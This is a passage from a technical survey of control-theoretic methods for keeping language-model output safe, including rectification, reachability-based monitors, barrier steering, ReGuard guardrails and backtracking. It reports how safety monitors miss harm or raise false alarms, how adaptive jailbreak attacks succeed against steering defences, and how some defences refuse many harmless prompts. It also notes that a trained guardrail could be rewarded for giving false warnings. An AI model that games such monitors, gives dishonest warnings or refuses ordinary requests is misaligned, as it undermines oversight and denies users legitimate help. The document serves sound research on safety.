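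Cao and colleagues justify the switch with their second theorem, whose requirements any policy's true value meets. Fatemi and colleagues had noted in 2021 that any policy's value satisfies the corresponding inequality. Q^π is never higher than Q*, so it sets a cap at least as strict.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) explains that a robot judged by the value of its current policy may treat some safe states as dead ends and avoid them unnecessarily. In text, almost every prefix that rectification penalises is "safe" in this sense, because a better continuation exists.

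### How well rectification worked

To train the value network, Cao and colleagues took the first 11 tokens of online comments and had a language model generate ten continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. Any continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5 received the reward of −1. The network, based on the smallest GPT-2 model, then scored candidate tokens while a larger model generated text.

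In practice they used a stricter cap,

(1 + Q(s, a) − ε) / (1 − ε),

and removed any token for which 1 + Q was below the threshold ε. Removal affects risky tokens however small their probabilities are, so it closes the gap left by the ceiling on individual tokens.

They tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated each one for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. "Filter" means sampling up to four continuations and accepting the first with a toxicity score of 0.01 or less, or the least toxic if none passes.

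| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 83.2 | 32.3 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3 | 16.8 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9 | 9.5 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Filter alone | 32.2 | 5.3 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, and filter | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The main result, the fall from 83.2% to 18.5%, is a large improvement, and it is more convincing because the judge in the test was different from the classifier used in training. (The paper's introduction lists the model as GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, while the results table lists it as GPT-2.) But the filter, which doesn't look ahead at all, did better than rectification at ε = 0.3 and slightly better on non-toxic prompts even at ε = 0.4. However, the filter can need four times as much text, and the two methods worked best together.

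Rectification also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 17.5 for GPT-2 XL to 17.6 at ε = 0.1, 18.5 at 0.2 and 21.6 at 0.3. These figures do not cover ε = 0.4, the setting used for the headline result.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and developers now train models to avoid toxic language, so the result is weak evidence of how much rectification would add to a current model. A 20-token continuation is also only about a sentence long, which leaves little room for the text to become toxic gradually or to recover.

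An example from Cao and colleagues shows how the options can narrow as a text goes on. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt about a shouting taxi driver, and it continued with a death threat that scored 96.2% for toxicity. When they switched rectification on just after the word "kill", the sentence continued differently and scored 44.1%. Switching it on one word earlier lowered the score to 5.4%. Acceptable continuations still existed after the later prefix, so it wasn't strictly a dead end, but they had become strained.

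The learned values probably aren't accurate probabilities. For each prompt, the training set included only the most and least toxic of the ten continuations. If each continuation of some prompt has a 10% chance of being toxic, the most toxic of ten will be toxic 65% of the time and the least toxic almost never, so about 33% of the retained examples will be toxic. A network trained on them would learn a risk of 0.33 where the model's real risk is 0.1. This matters little if a developer only uses the values to rank tokens and tunes ε by experiment, but it makes 1 + Q an unreliable estimate of the chance of a harmless ending.

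### Capping the two-sentence example

In the two-sentence example, the model's first sentence is hostile 20% of the time and neutral otherwise. The second sentence is hostile 90% of the time after a hostile opening and 5% of the time after a neutral one. Only a hostile second sentence counts as harm, so the total probability of harm is 22%.

| Choice | Optimal value | Value under the model's own policy | Cap from the model's value |
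|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile opening | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neutral opening | 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hostile second sentence | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neutral second sentence or retraction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The optimal value of a hostile opening is 0 because a retraction is available, so a cap based on Q* leaves the first choice alone. The model's own value gives a cap of 0.1, half the current probability. If we apply that cap to the first choice only, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.8, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.111 and 0.889. The harm is then

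0.111 × 0.9 + 0.889 × 0.05 = 0.144.

Rescaling has pushed the hostile opening back above its cap of 0.1. Giving all the spare probability to the neutral opening would keep both openings within their caps and reduce the harm to 0.135. The exploration policy in Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also divides by the sum of the caps, so it exceeds the caps whenever they sum to less than 1.

Now suppose we leave the first choice alone and cap only the second, with a perfect judge. The cap on a hostile second sentence is 0, so the harm disappears. But a fifth of the texts then consist of an insult followed by a retraction. Capping both choices reduces that share to 11%. In this example, foresight protects the quality of the writing more than its safety. It would also protect safety if the developer counted retracted insults as harm, or if the reader saw each sentence as the model wrote it.

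### Dead-end theory or a forecast of habits?

Rectification can reasonably be counted as dead-end theory. Its definition explicitly allows for uncertain outcomes, its proofs extend the earlier ones, and a cap based on Q^π is at least as strict as one based on Q*, so it stops everything the original theory would have stopped. The medical work didn't apply the theory exactly either. Fatemi and colleagues used the median value of the 25 treatments, rather than the best, to decide whether a patient was in a dead end, because the highest estimates were unreliable.

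However, the theory is about what will happen whatever anyone does, while Q^π only predicts what will happen if the model carries on as usual. The difference may be the benefit of a better treatment for a patient, but for text it is typically almost the whole risk, as with the 0 and −0.9 in the example. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) describe the same quantity without dead ends or a controller in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a process with transition probabilities but no decisions, and ask how likely the model's own sampling is to produce a harmful text. This seems the more accurate description of what rectification learns.

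The name wouldn't matter much if developers used the number in the same way under both descriptions, but the forecast reading suggests a better rule. Bayes' theorem gives the next-token distribution conditional on a harmless ending:

π(a | s, harmless) ∝ π(a | s) × P(harmless | s, a).

If the model's own values are accurate, the second factor is 1 + Q^π, so one should multiply each probability by this number instead of capping it there. Multiplying affects every risky token, including those with small probabilities, and needs no threshold.

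The next table compares the rules on the two-sentence example. The last column is for a judge that misses one in ten hostile second sentences, both when it labels the training data and when it checks the text.

| Rule | Harm, perfect judge | Hostile openings, perfect judge | Harm, imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.22 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Cap the first choice | 0.144 | 11% | 0.213 |
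| Cap the second choice | 0 | 20% | 0.099 |
| Cap both | 0 | 11% | 0.095 |
| Multiply at both | 0 | 2.6% | 0.027 |

With the imperfect judge, capping only the second choice leaves a surprising amount of harm. After a hostile opening, undetected hostile sentences have a probability of 0.09 and retractions 0.1, so nearly half of what remains is hostile. Multiplying at the first step makes hostile openings rare. It gives the same distribution as drawing complete texts and discarding those the judge flags, which would take about 1.3 attempts per text here. When most texts are harmless, redrawing flagged texts may take less compute than training a value network.

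Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the multiplication rule to GPT-2 Large in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. They estimate how the text will continue with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which software can add up all the continuations exactly, and they feed it information from the language model's internal state. Average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, while generation took 14% longer and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. This is another result on an old model, but the method didn't require the idea of a dead end.

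Unlike a true dead end, a forecast also goes out of date when the model is retrained or the sampling settings change. The filter can make it out of date too. Once a perfect check guards the second sentence in the example, a hostile opening carries no risk, but the old forecast still puts it at 0.9. Forecasts can still be useful after a change. The value network trained on GPT-2 XL's text reduced GPT-3's toxicity on a set of difficult prompts from 53.8% to 4.9%. But a developer should measure the forecast again on the system that will run.

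If a forecast is merely bad, the software can still steer the model towards one of its less likely continuations, but at a true dead end it has to abandon the text and start again from an earlier prefix. People using reachability methods face the same choice between analyzing what a controller could achieve and what the model will probably do.

### Where text does have dead ends

Length limits create real dead ends. A model with five tokens left can't write a ten-token retraction, so the state has to include the number of tokens remaining. This probably affected the rectification experiments too. An insult that ended at token 18 left room for only two more tokens, although the same model could have recovered with a longer limit.

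Strict formats also create dead ends. Software can force a model to produce valid output, such as a data record in a fixed layout, by blocking any token that would break the format's rules. But an allowed token can still make a valid ending impossible, for example by opening a bracket when the length limit leaves no room to close it.

These dead ends are easy to find exactly. A finite automaton can track what the format still requires, and many prefixes share a state, so software can work backwards from the valid endings and cover every case. Yidou-Weng and colleagues combined an automaton with their forecasts on a task where each sentence had to contain certain words. Their method met the requirement every time, while FUDGE, an earlier method with a learned predictor, met it 47% of the time.

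A model can fail to finish without being in a dead end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes a method that rewards unusual outputs, which can lead a model to choose the same token repeatedly and never finish. A valid ending is still available, but the model's policy won't reach one. The remedy is a penalty that grows each time the model returns to the same state.

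A format can also rule out the safe answer. Suppose a medical form requires a positive number in its "dose" field and has no way to record a refusal. If no dose would be safe for the patient, the model is in a dead end before it has written anything, and steering won't help. The developer has to add a permitted value such as "none" or "ask a doctor".

Showing a reader something like a stolen password is a point of no return, and so is an irreversible tool call. A service that shows replies as the model writes them could therefore hold back each sentence until it passes a check, which would add a short delay.

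## Forecasting harm and steering away from it: reachability

Reachability analysis, much like dead-end theory, identifies the states from which nobody can prevent failure. It also measures how close a process will come to failing and provides a rule for when to step in. Which states are beyond rescue depends on who chooses the next step and what they are trying to achieve. Papers that apply the method to text sometimes change these assumptions between the definition and the experiment.

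### The safety value function

Engineers begin with a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in the failure set. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the margin could be the distance between them minus five. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from then on, if the controller does its best to keep that smallest margin large:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over t of ℓ(sₜ)).

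If V is 3, the aircraft will come no closer than eight miles. If V is zero or less, they will come too close whatever the pilot does, and the set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. The value satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over u of V(next state after u)}.

The worst margin ahead is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best available action u. Unlike most value functions in reinforcement learning, which add up rewards, this one keeps the minimum. For text, it therefore behaves like the worst-prefix score discussed earlier, which doesn't change when harmless text or a retraction is added.

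The second aircraft has a pilot too, whom the first pilot can't control. A cautious analysis assumes that the second pilot does the worst possible thing, called the disturbance d:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over u of (min over d of V(next state after u and d))}.

A state with a positive value is then safe against every disturbance the engineers allowed for, which is why reachability has a reputation for strong guarantees.

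The tube contains only states where every control leads to failure. The set of states where some control leads to failure is much larger, since nearly any pilot could cause a collision on purpose. For text from an untruncated sampler, that larger set contains practically every prefix, and the tube contains almost none until the harm is complete. A third set contains the states that lead to failure if nobody intervenes. It is the easiest to estimate and the one researchers have estimated for language models.

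### BRT-Align and its missing controller

Karnik and Bansal named their method BRT-Align after the backward reachable tube. They define the tube as the states that lead to harmful text for every control, where a control is a vector added to the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another). But the value they compute is

V(zₜ) = min over τ ≥ t of ℓ(z_τ),

with no maximum over controls. They explain that this describes the model running without intervention, yet they still call a harmful completion "inevitable" once V falls to zero. Their own steering results contradict that. If the flagged states belonged to the tube they define, no control could rescue any of the texts, and BRT-Align rescued more than half.

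So the monitor, much like the value network in rectification, forecasts how the model tends to behave. The forecast could still be good, but it depends on three simplifications.

The state z is the activation vector of the latest token at layer 20. This vector carries some information about earlier tokens, but the model's next step also uses stored activations from all of them. Two texts with almost the same vector can therefore continue differently. Karnik and Bansal accept this loss of information to keep the state a fixed size.

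They also assume greedy decoding, so that each state has exactly one successor.

Finally, a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets defines failure. It gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c. This detects offensive style more than danger. One test set, UltraSafety, has 3,000 prompts that ask for harmful instructions and try to defeat safety training. The classifier marked between 95.95% and 99.60% of the five models' ordinary answers as safe. Some of those answers were presumably refusals, but the classifier would also pass politely worded dangerous instructions.

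Karnik and Bansal trained two versions of the value network. The first, RL-BRT-Align, uses a discounted Bellman equation with γ = 0.99:

V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)}.

The second, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, labels every prefix with the margin of the finished text.

Discounting limits how far ahead the first version can forecast harm. Suppose every prefix has a margin of 0.4 until the text ends in an offensive passage with a margin of −0.4. At n tokens before the end, the equation gives V = 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ, which turns positive at n = 69, so the warning can come at most 68 tokens ahead. If the passage is only mildly offensive, with a margin of −0.1, the limit falls to 22 tokens.

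For the Llama2-7b model, the monitors compared as follows. SaP and RE-Control are earlier methods that also treat generation as a dynamical system.

| Monitor | Offensive texts flagged | Inoffensive texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| SAMPLE-BRT-Align | 96.0% | 84.0% |

Both versions of BRT-Align are far more useful than the alternatives here. Still, most ordinary texts are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. On BeaverTails, a set of questions about 14 kinds of harm, the classifier labeled 14.09% of this model's unmodified answers offensive. If the rates in the table hold there, 1,000 answers would include 141 offensive ones, and RL-BRT-Align would flag 139 of them along with 215 inoffensive ones, so three in five alarms would be false. A developer might accept that if an alarm triggers a mild correction,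 but probably not if it cuts the answer off.

RL-BRT-Align raised its first correct alarm after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, and SAMPLE-BRT-Align after 10 to 29. Karnik and Bansal report that RL-BRT-Align anticipates harm by 7 to 10 tokens. But the published averages are measured from the start of the response, while lead time is the number of tokens between the alarm and the point where the text becomes offensive. A monitor that flagged every response at the first token would get the best possible score on their measure.

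### What greedy analysis misses

In the two-sentence example, only a hostile second sentence counts as harm. If each kind of sentence is a single option, greedy decoding picks two neutral sentences. Someone who analyzes only greedy decoding would therefore conclude that the prompt is safe, but if the deployed model samples, 22% of its texts end with a hostile sentence.

| Who chooses the sentences | From the prompt | After a hostile opening |
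|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Safe | Certain harm |
| Ordinary sampling | 22% harm | 90% harm |
| A controller avoiding harm | Safe | Safe |
| An opponent seeking harm | Certain harm | Certain harm |

All four rows describe the same model. BRT-Align defines its value as in the third row but computes the one in the first. The second row is what most chatbot users get.

Greedy analysis can also exaggerate the risk of harm. If a hostile second sentence had a probability of 0.51 after some opening, harm would be certain under greedy analysis, although nearly half the sampled texts would be fine.

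A developer could instead train the value network on sampled texts, labelling each prefix with the margin of the finished one. With a perfect classifier the labels would be 0.5 and −0.5, and the network would learn their average, which at the prompt is

0.78 × 0.5 − 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.28.

That is still positive, so a monitor with a threshold of zero would again classify the prompt as safe. A threshold of 0.3 would flag it. In general, a threshold α flags any prefix whose chance of harm is at least 0.5 − α. Karnik and Bansal used thresholds as high as 0.3, but they chose them to maximize a combined score for safety, coherence and variety of wording. For a model that samples, it makes more sense to choose an acceptable risk first and then check on fresh samples that the threshold keeps the risk within that limit.

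### Steering with the forecast

When V is at or below the threshold, BRT-Align samples vectors of length at most R and adds the one with the highest predicted value to the activations. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

A standard safety filter would wait until failure was about to become unavoidable, which for text rarely happens before the harm itself. Leaving out the controller therefore helps in practice, because a forecast of what the model will do by itself gives the filter a reason to act early.

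Karnik and Bansal describe the change to the activations as minimal, but their rule searches for the safest vector within the radius, not the smallest one that would work. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose a radius of 100, although the longest layer-20 vector they measured for that model had a length of 80, so a change that large could overwrite the state entirely.

The table gives the results for RL-BRT-Align, averaged over the three test sets. The first column of figures covers only prompts whose original answers were offensive.

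| Model | Offensive answers made safe | All answers safe, before | All answers safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

SaP and RE-Control made between 12% and 48% of the offensive answers safe, so BRT-Align is a clear improvement by this measure. But fixing two thirds of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers should have raised its overall rate of safe answers to about 99.4%, and the reported rate is lower. Steering most likely also made some inoffensive answers offensive. SaP and RE-Control fixed 40% of this model's offensive answers, yet its overall rate fell slightly, to 98.0%. Almost any disturbance will fix some of the answers that went wrong the first time, so results on those prompts alone overstate how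 well a method works.

Some of the successes are also odd. In one, Llama2-7b's original output invited the reader to imagine being a child victim of sexual violence, which is upsetting but insults nobody. With steering, the output became a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". In another, steering changed Qwen2-1.5B's output from Holocaust denial to barely coherent sentences affirming that the Holocaust happened. The same tweet classifier supplied the training labels and determined what counted as a success.

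### Barrier functions

A control barrier function needs no long forecast. It is a score b(h) that is zero or more in the safe set, and the controller keeps the score from falling too fast:

rate of change of b ≥ −α b.

The condition allows the score to drop quickly far inside the safe set, but not at all at the boundary, where b = 0. A process that starts in the safe set therefore stays there if the equations of motion are right and some control always satisfies the condition.

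BarrierSteer, the method in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), learns the score by training a classifier on layer-20 activations from safe and unsafe responses. Every token gets the label of its whole response, so the harmless first words of a dangerous answer count as unsafe examples. This helps the classifier predict some harm before it appears in the text, even though the barrier condition does not look ahead.

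If a new activation vector hₜ falls outside the safe set, BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to the model's own movement, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, that satisfies

∇b(hₜ) · u + α b(hₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which the score rises fastest. It then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. A formula gives the answer directly, so the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP.

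This calculation leaves out the language model's own rule for producing the next vector and assumes that the activations move exactly as the controller pushes them, at least for one step. Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected state satisfies the barrier condition, and that a state outside the safe set moves back towards it. They acknowledge that these results hold only for the learned score and the activations, not for the text. A sampler can still draw a harmful token from a state that the score classifies as safe.

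The method nevertheless worked well in their tests. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

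The training data came from the same nine known attacks used in the test, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, is a harder test, and the benefit against it ranged from almost complete to slight. Gemma's figure varied by about 23 points between training runs. Qwen2-1.5B's score on school maths problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although Tran and colleagues say that the method preserves the models' usefulness. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on Qwen2-1.5B to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

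Barriers are also easy to combine. Tran and colleagues trained 14 of them separately, one for each category of harm, and merged them into a smooth approximation of their minimum. The combined barrier reduced Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, while single barriers reduced it to 4.7% on average. A developer could add a barrier for a new rule without retraining the existing ones.

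An ordinary barrier lets the state get arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a small error could push it over. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that grows without limit as the clearance shrinks towards a chosen minimum ε. They prove that the clearance never falls below the smaller of its starting value and a target above ε.

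Singh and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Depth through the layers stands in for time, so a trajectory is one pass through the network with a fixed number of tokens, and the theorem doesn't cover the generation of new tokens. The controller pushes on the first token's representation continuously and as hard as necessary, while a smooth classifier scores the last token. The theorem applies only as long as the push can influence that score. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

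The simulation used a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier. Two runs with the new filter still fell below the minimum clearance of 0.1, probably because the software updated the control at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates.

| | BRT-Align | BarrierSteer | Singh and colleagues |
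|---|---|---|---|
| State | Latest token's activations | Latest token's activations | All tokens' representations, layer by layer |
| Assumed dynamics | One successor per state | For one step, the state goes where the controller pushes it | Known, smooth equations |
| Guarantee | None for the learned value | Local, about the learned score | A minimum clearance in the idealised model |

The guarantees get stronger from left to right, but the models they describe become less like a working chatbot. All three depend on a classifier to connect the score to what a reader would call harmful.

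### When the user holds the controls

So far the controller has been the developer's filter. Control theory can also describe how a user influences the model through prompts.

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues treat a conversation as a system in which the user's turns are the controls. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier labels as equivalent, so paraphrases count as one target. They first show that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a tiny probability. This is close to the observation that a softmax sampler can produce any text.

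Soatto and colleagues' second, much stronger claim is that chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it almost surely. One input can't do this for two different meanings, so each meaning needs its own input. They argue for controllability from a postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings essentially one to one. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it was not feasible at the time. They tested instead whether a language model can judge complete sentences, which does not test the postulate.

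In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". In one task, a user asks for a story with a formality score between 0 and 1. For up to five turns, the user tells the model the score a program gave its story and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of three small models could cover the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot the target even when told their previous score. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given one turn and no examples, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Other tasks were easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request.

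The two papers ask different questions. Soatto and colleagues ask whether any prompt at all could lead to a given meaning. Cheng and colleagues draw requests from a fixed distribution, ignore outcomes with a probability below some p, and count a value as controllable only if the model can reach it from most conversation openings (90% in the formality task). To observe every one of N possible outcomes that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, they need at least N samples and at least

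m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

For two outcomes, safe and unsafe, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 368 samples. Suppose one request in a million produces a particular harmful answer. That answer is reachable in Soatto and colleagues' sense, but a study with 368 samples would almost certainly miss it. Lowering p to one in a million to cover it would take about 3.7 million samples.

Cheng and colleagues provide a case where both findings hold. They checked by hand that some input could produce the extreme formality scores, but the models still failed to produce them reliably on request. This doesn't settle the stronger claim about almost certain control, because they didn't sample all possible prompts.

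Finding that a model is hard to control therefore doesn't show that it is safe. The model may fail to give an ordinary user the tone they asked for and still give a determined user a dangerous answer. To guarantee safety against the determined user, the analysis would have to treat the user's turns as the disturbance, as it does the second pilot's manoeuvres.

Soatto and colleagues sketch such a problem, in which the designer adds their own control to maximise the number of turns an adversary needs to reach a toxic state while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. They don't expect a tractable solution for current systems unless the dynamics are much simpler. They suggest running the model forward from a partial text to estimate the total probability that it ends badly, which avoids the greedy assumption. They also argue that a model trained on toxic text can resist an adversary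 for longer than one trained only on clean text, because it recognises toxicity better.

### Why refusing can be unsafe

Reachability analysis is useful for agents because the world may keep changing after an agent stops acting, whereas a chatbot's text stays as it is once the chatbot stops writing.

The simulated car in Pandya and colleagues' experiments travels at a constant 10 metres per second and has no brake. Its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and the model chooses a direction every half second. Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies straight ahead. The tightest turn clears it only if the centre of the turning circle is at least 12 + 10 = 22 metres from the obstacle's centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the car must start turning at least √(22² − 12²) ≈ 18.4 metres from the obstacle's centre, or 8.4 metres from its edge.

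The car can still turn away when it is 12 metres from the edge. If the model declines to answer and the car therefore goes straight for half a second, it ends up 7 metres from the edge and inside the backward reachable tube, where it will crash whatever the model does next.

A monitor that checks only the next step would also miss this. When the car is 7 metres from the obstacle, another half second of driving leaves it 2 metres away. The next action therefore causes no collision, and the monitor would allow it.

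### A guardrail with a recovery plan

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor, a fallback policy and a switch. The monitor takes a state z, which is a record of recent observations and actions, and an action a proposed by the agent. It estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will follow if the agent takes that action and the fallback policy then acts to keep the margin as large as possible. The margin is the outcome-based one described earlier. If the estimate is positive, the switch lets the agent's action through. Otherwise, it substitutes an action chosen by the fallback policy.

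An action can take many tokens, but the margin changes only when the state of the world changes. ReGuard therefore discounts between actions, not between the tokens within an action. This avoids a problem in BRT-Align, where a long sentence would reduce how far ahead the method can forecast harm.

Its Bellman equation also averages over the next observations, whereas a cautious analysis would use the worst one. Suppose a purchase leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth −5 otherwise. The average is 2.5, so the monitor would approve the purchase even though it fails half the time. Averaging doesn't matter for a car with predictable steering, but it would matter for the shopper whose partner may have emptied the joint account. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version for records that fit several states of the world but don't develop it.

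They trained a one-billion-parameter language model as the guardrail and first let it steer by itself, using written descriptions of the scene.

| Who steers | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

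ReGuard comes fairly close to the controller with perfect information, though it took 66 hours to train, compared with one hour for the controller. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer models that reason at length might do much better. The comparison shows that learning from outcomes works, but it doesn't show that only a specialised guardrail can steer away from harm.

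ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. When an action would lead to failure even if the fallback policy took over afterwards, the monitor predicted the failure only 56% of the time. It overestimated the chance of recovery, which is the more dangerous error for a filter.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models and compared it with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier. The monitor stopped the simulation when it predicted that the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because a stopped simulation can't crash, and it got no more cars to the goal than the unprotected models. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped because, as in the example above, the monitor often detected the danger too late. ReGuard got the most cars to the goal with all three models.

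In the shopping experiment, a cart holds up to ten items, and the agent can remove at most five before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts, so the agent can start over the $50 budget and still succeed. Suppose the cart holds ten items at $9 each. Five removals bring the total down to $45. If the agent wastes one action, the lowest total it can reach is $54, and failure is certain.

ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model that ReGuard started from met it for five. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems. Rejecting any order above $50 would also prevent overspending, but the learned fallback is useful because the user still gets some of the shopping.

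In the driver-assistance experiment, the guardrail can only advise a simulated driver, which tests whether it can work when another decision-maker chooses the actions. The table gives failure rates when the guardrail gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous.

| Simulated driver | Alone | With ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
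| Follows only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The benefit is large for the ordinary driver and modest for the stubborn one. When the guardrail advised at every step, training on outcomes lowered the ordinary driver's failure rate only slightly from the figure given earlier, to 15.1%, and the stubborn driver's by about ten points, to 46.5%.

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for any of this, though they point to statistical methods that could provide one after training. Their guardrail, ReGuard, also enforces only the safety rule it was trained on. With the stubborn driver, it emphasised the danger of the obstacle and wrote its instruction in capital letters, which was appropriate because the obstacle was real. But training would reward a false warning just as much if it kept the car on course, since the margin measures only the car's distance from obstacles and the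 edges of the road. A developer who wants honest advice has to add a separate limit on what the guardrail may say.

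## Learning by trial and error: safe exploration

ReGuard learned to steer in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. A program that learns to fly by controlling a real helicopter can destroy it, and a hospital that compares doses by trying them on patients can harm those patients. Safe exploration deals with cases like these, where a trial can do damage that later improvement can't repair.

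The constrained MDP doesn't prevent this damage, because it limits only the policy that comes out of training. Suppose training passes through policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, one per trial. A developer who cares only about the finished product needs J_C(π_K) ≤ d, while safe exploration requires

J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K.

If a helicopter controller crashes on 20% of its first 1,000 flights and 1% of later ones, it ends up within a 1% crash limit, but only after the developer has lost about 200 helicopters.

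### Text that nobody reads

Most of this problem disappears for text. The model in the two-sentence example ends with a hostile sentence 22% of the time, so drawing 10,000 samples at the start of training will produce about 2,200 harmful texts. If a program scores and then deletes them, they insult nobody. The learner also doesn't need a safe way back to an earlier state, because software can restart generation from any prefix.

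Harmful samples may be useful in training because GRPO compares the responses within a group, so it can directly discourage a hostile ending only if some response in the group has one. A developer who copied the rule from robotics and stopped the model from ever writing harmful text in training would also lose these examples.

All this depends on nobody reading the samples, but Dai and colleagues' annotators read the model's responses, including the harmful ones. A company that trains a model on its users' ratings is running trials on those users, so the classical limit applies to every intermediate model it serves. Stored samples can also leak or end up in a later model's training data.

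### Backtracking: discarding a bad start

A deployed model can also discard text before anyone reads it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The abandoned text stays in the prefix, which keeps growing as before, and may help the model write a safer second attempt.

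Zhang and colleagues assume at most one reset per reply. An earlier method let the model delete single tokens any number of times, which meant treating generation as an MDP with deletions. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid that formulation because it doesn't obviously fit the usual training algorithms.

Each training example has a prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. The researchers cut the unsafe response at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled the remaining fragment unsafe. In the first stage, the model receives the prompt and the fragment and learns to continue with the reset token and the safe response. It doesn't learn to generate the fragment itself, since that would make unsafe openings more likely.

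The second stage uses DPO on two kinds of pair:

| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Unsafe fragment, reset, safe response | The whole unsafe response |
| The whole safe response | Safe fragment, reset, unsafe response |

The first kind seems to reward the model for starting badly. But both responses in a pair begin with the same fragment, and DPO uses only the difference between their log-probabilities (each measured relative to the reference model). For the first kind, this difference contains

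[log π(fragment) + log π(reset and safe response | fragment)] − [log π(fragment) + log π(rest of unsafe response | fragment)].

The fragment's own probability cancels, so the comparison concerns only what the model does next.

The next table gives the results on 1,033 harmful prompts. Both versions of each model had supervised training and DPO on the same data, but only one version learned to reset.

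| Model | Unsafe, greedy decoding | Unsafe, one sample | Unsafe at least once in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no resets | 10.8% | 25.2% | Over 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
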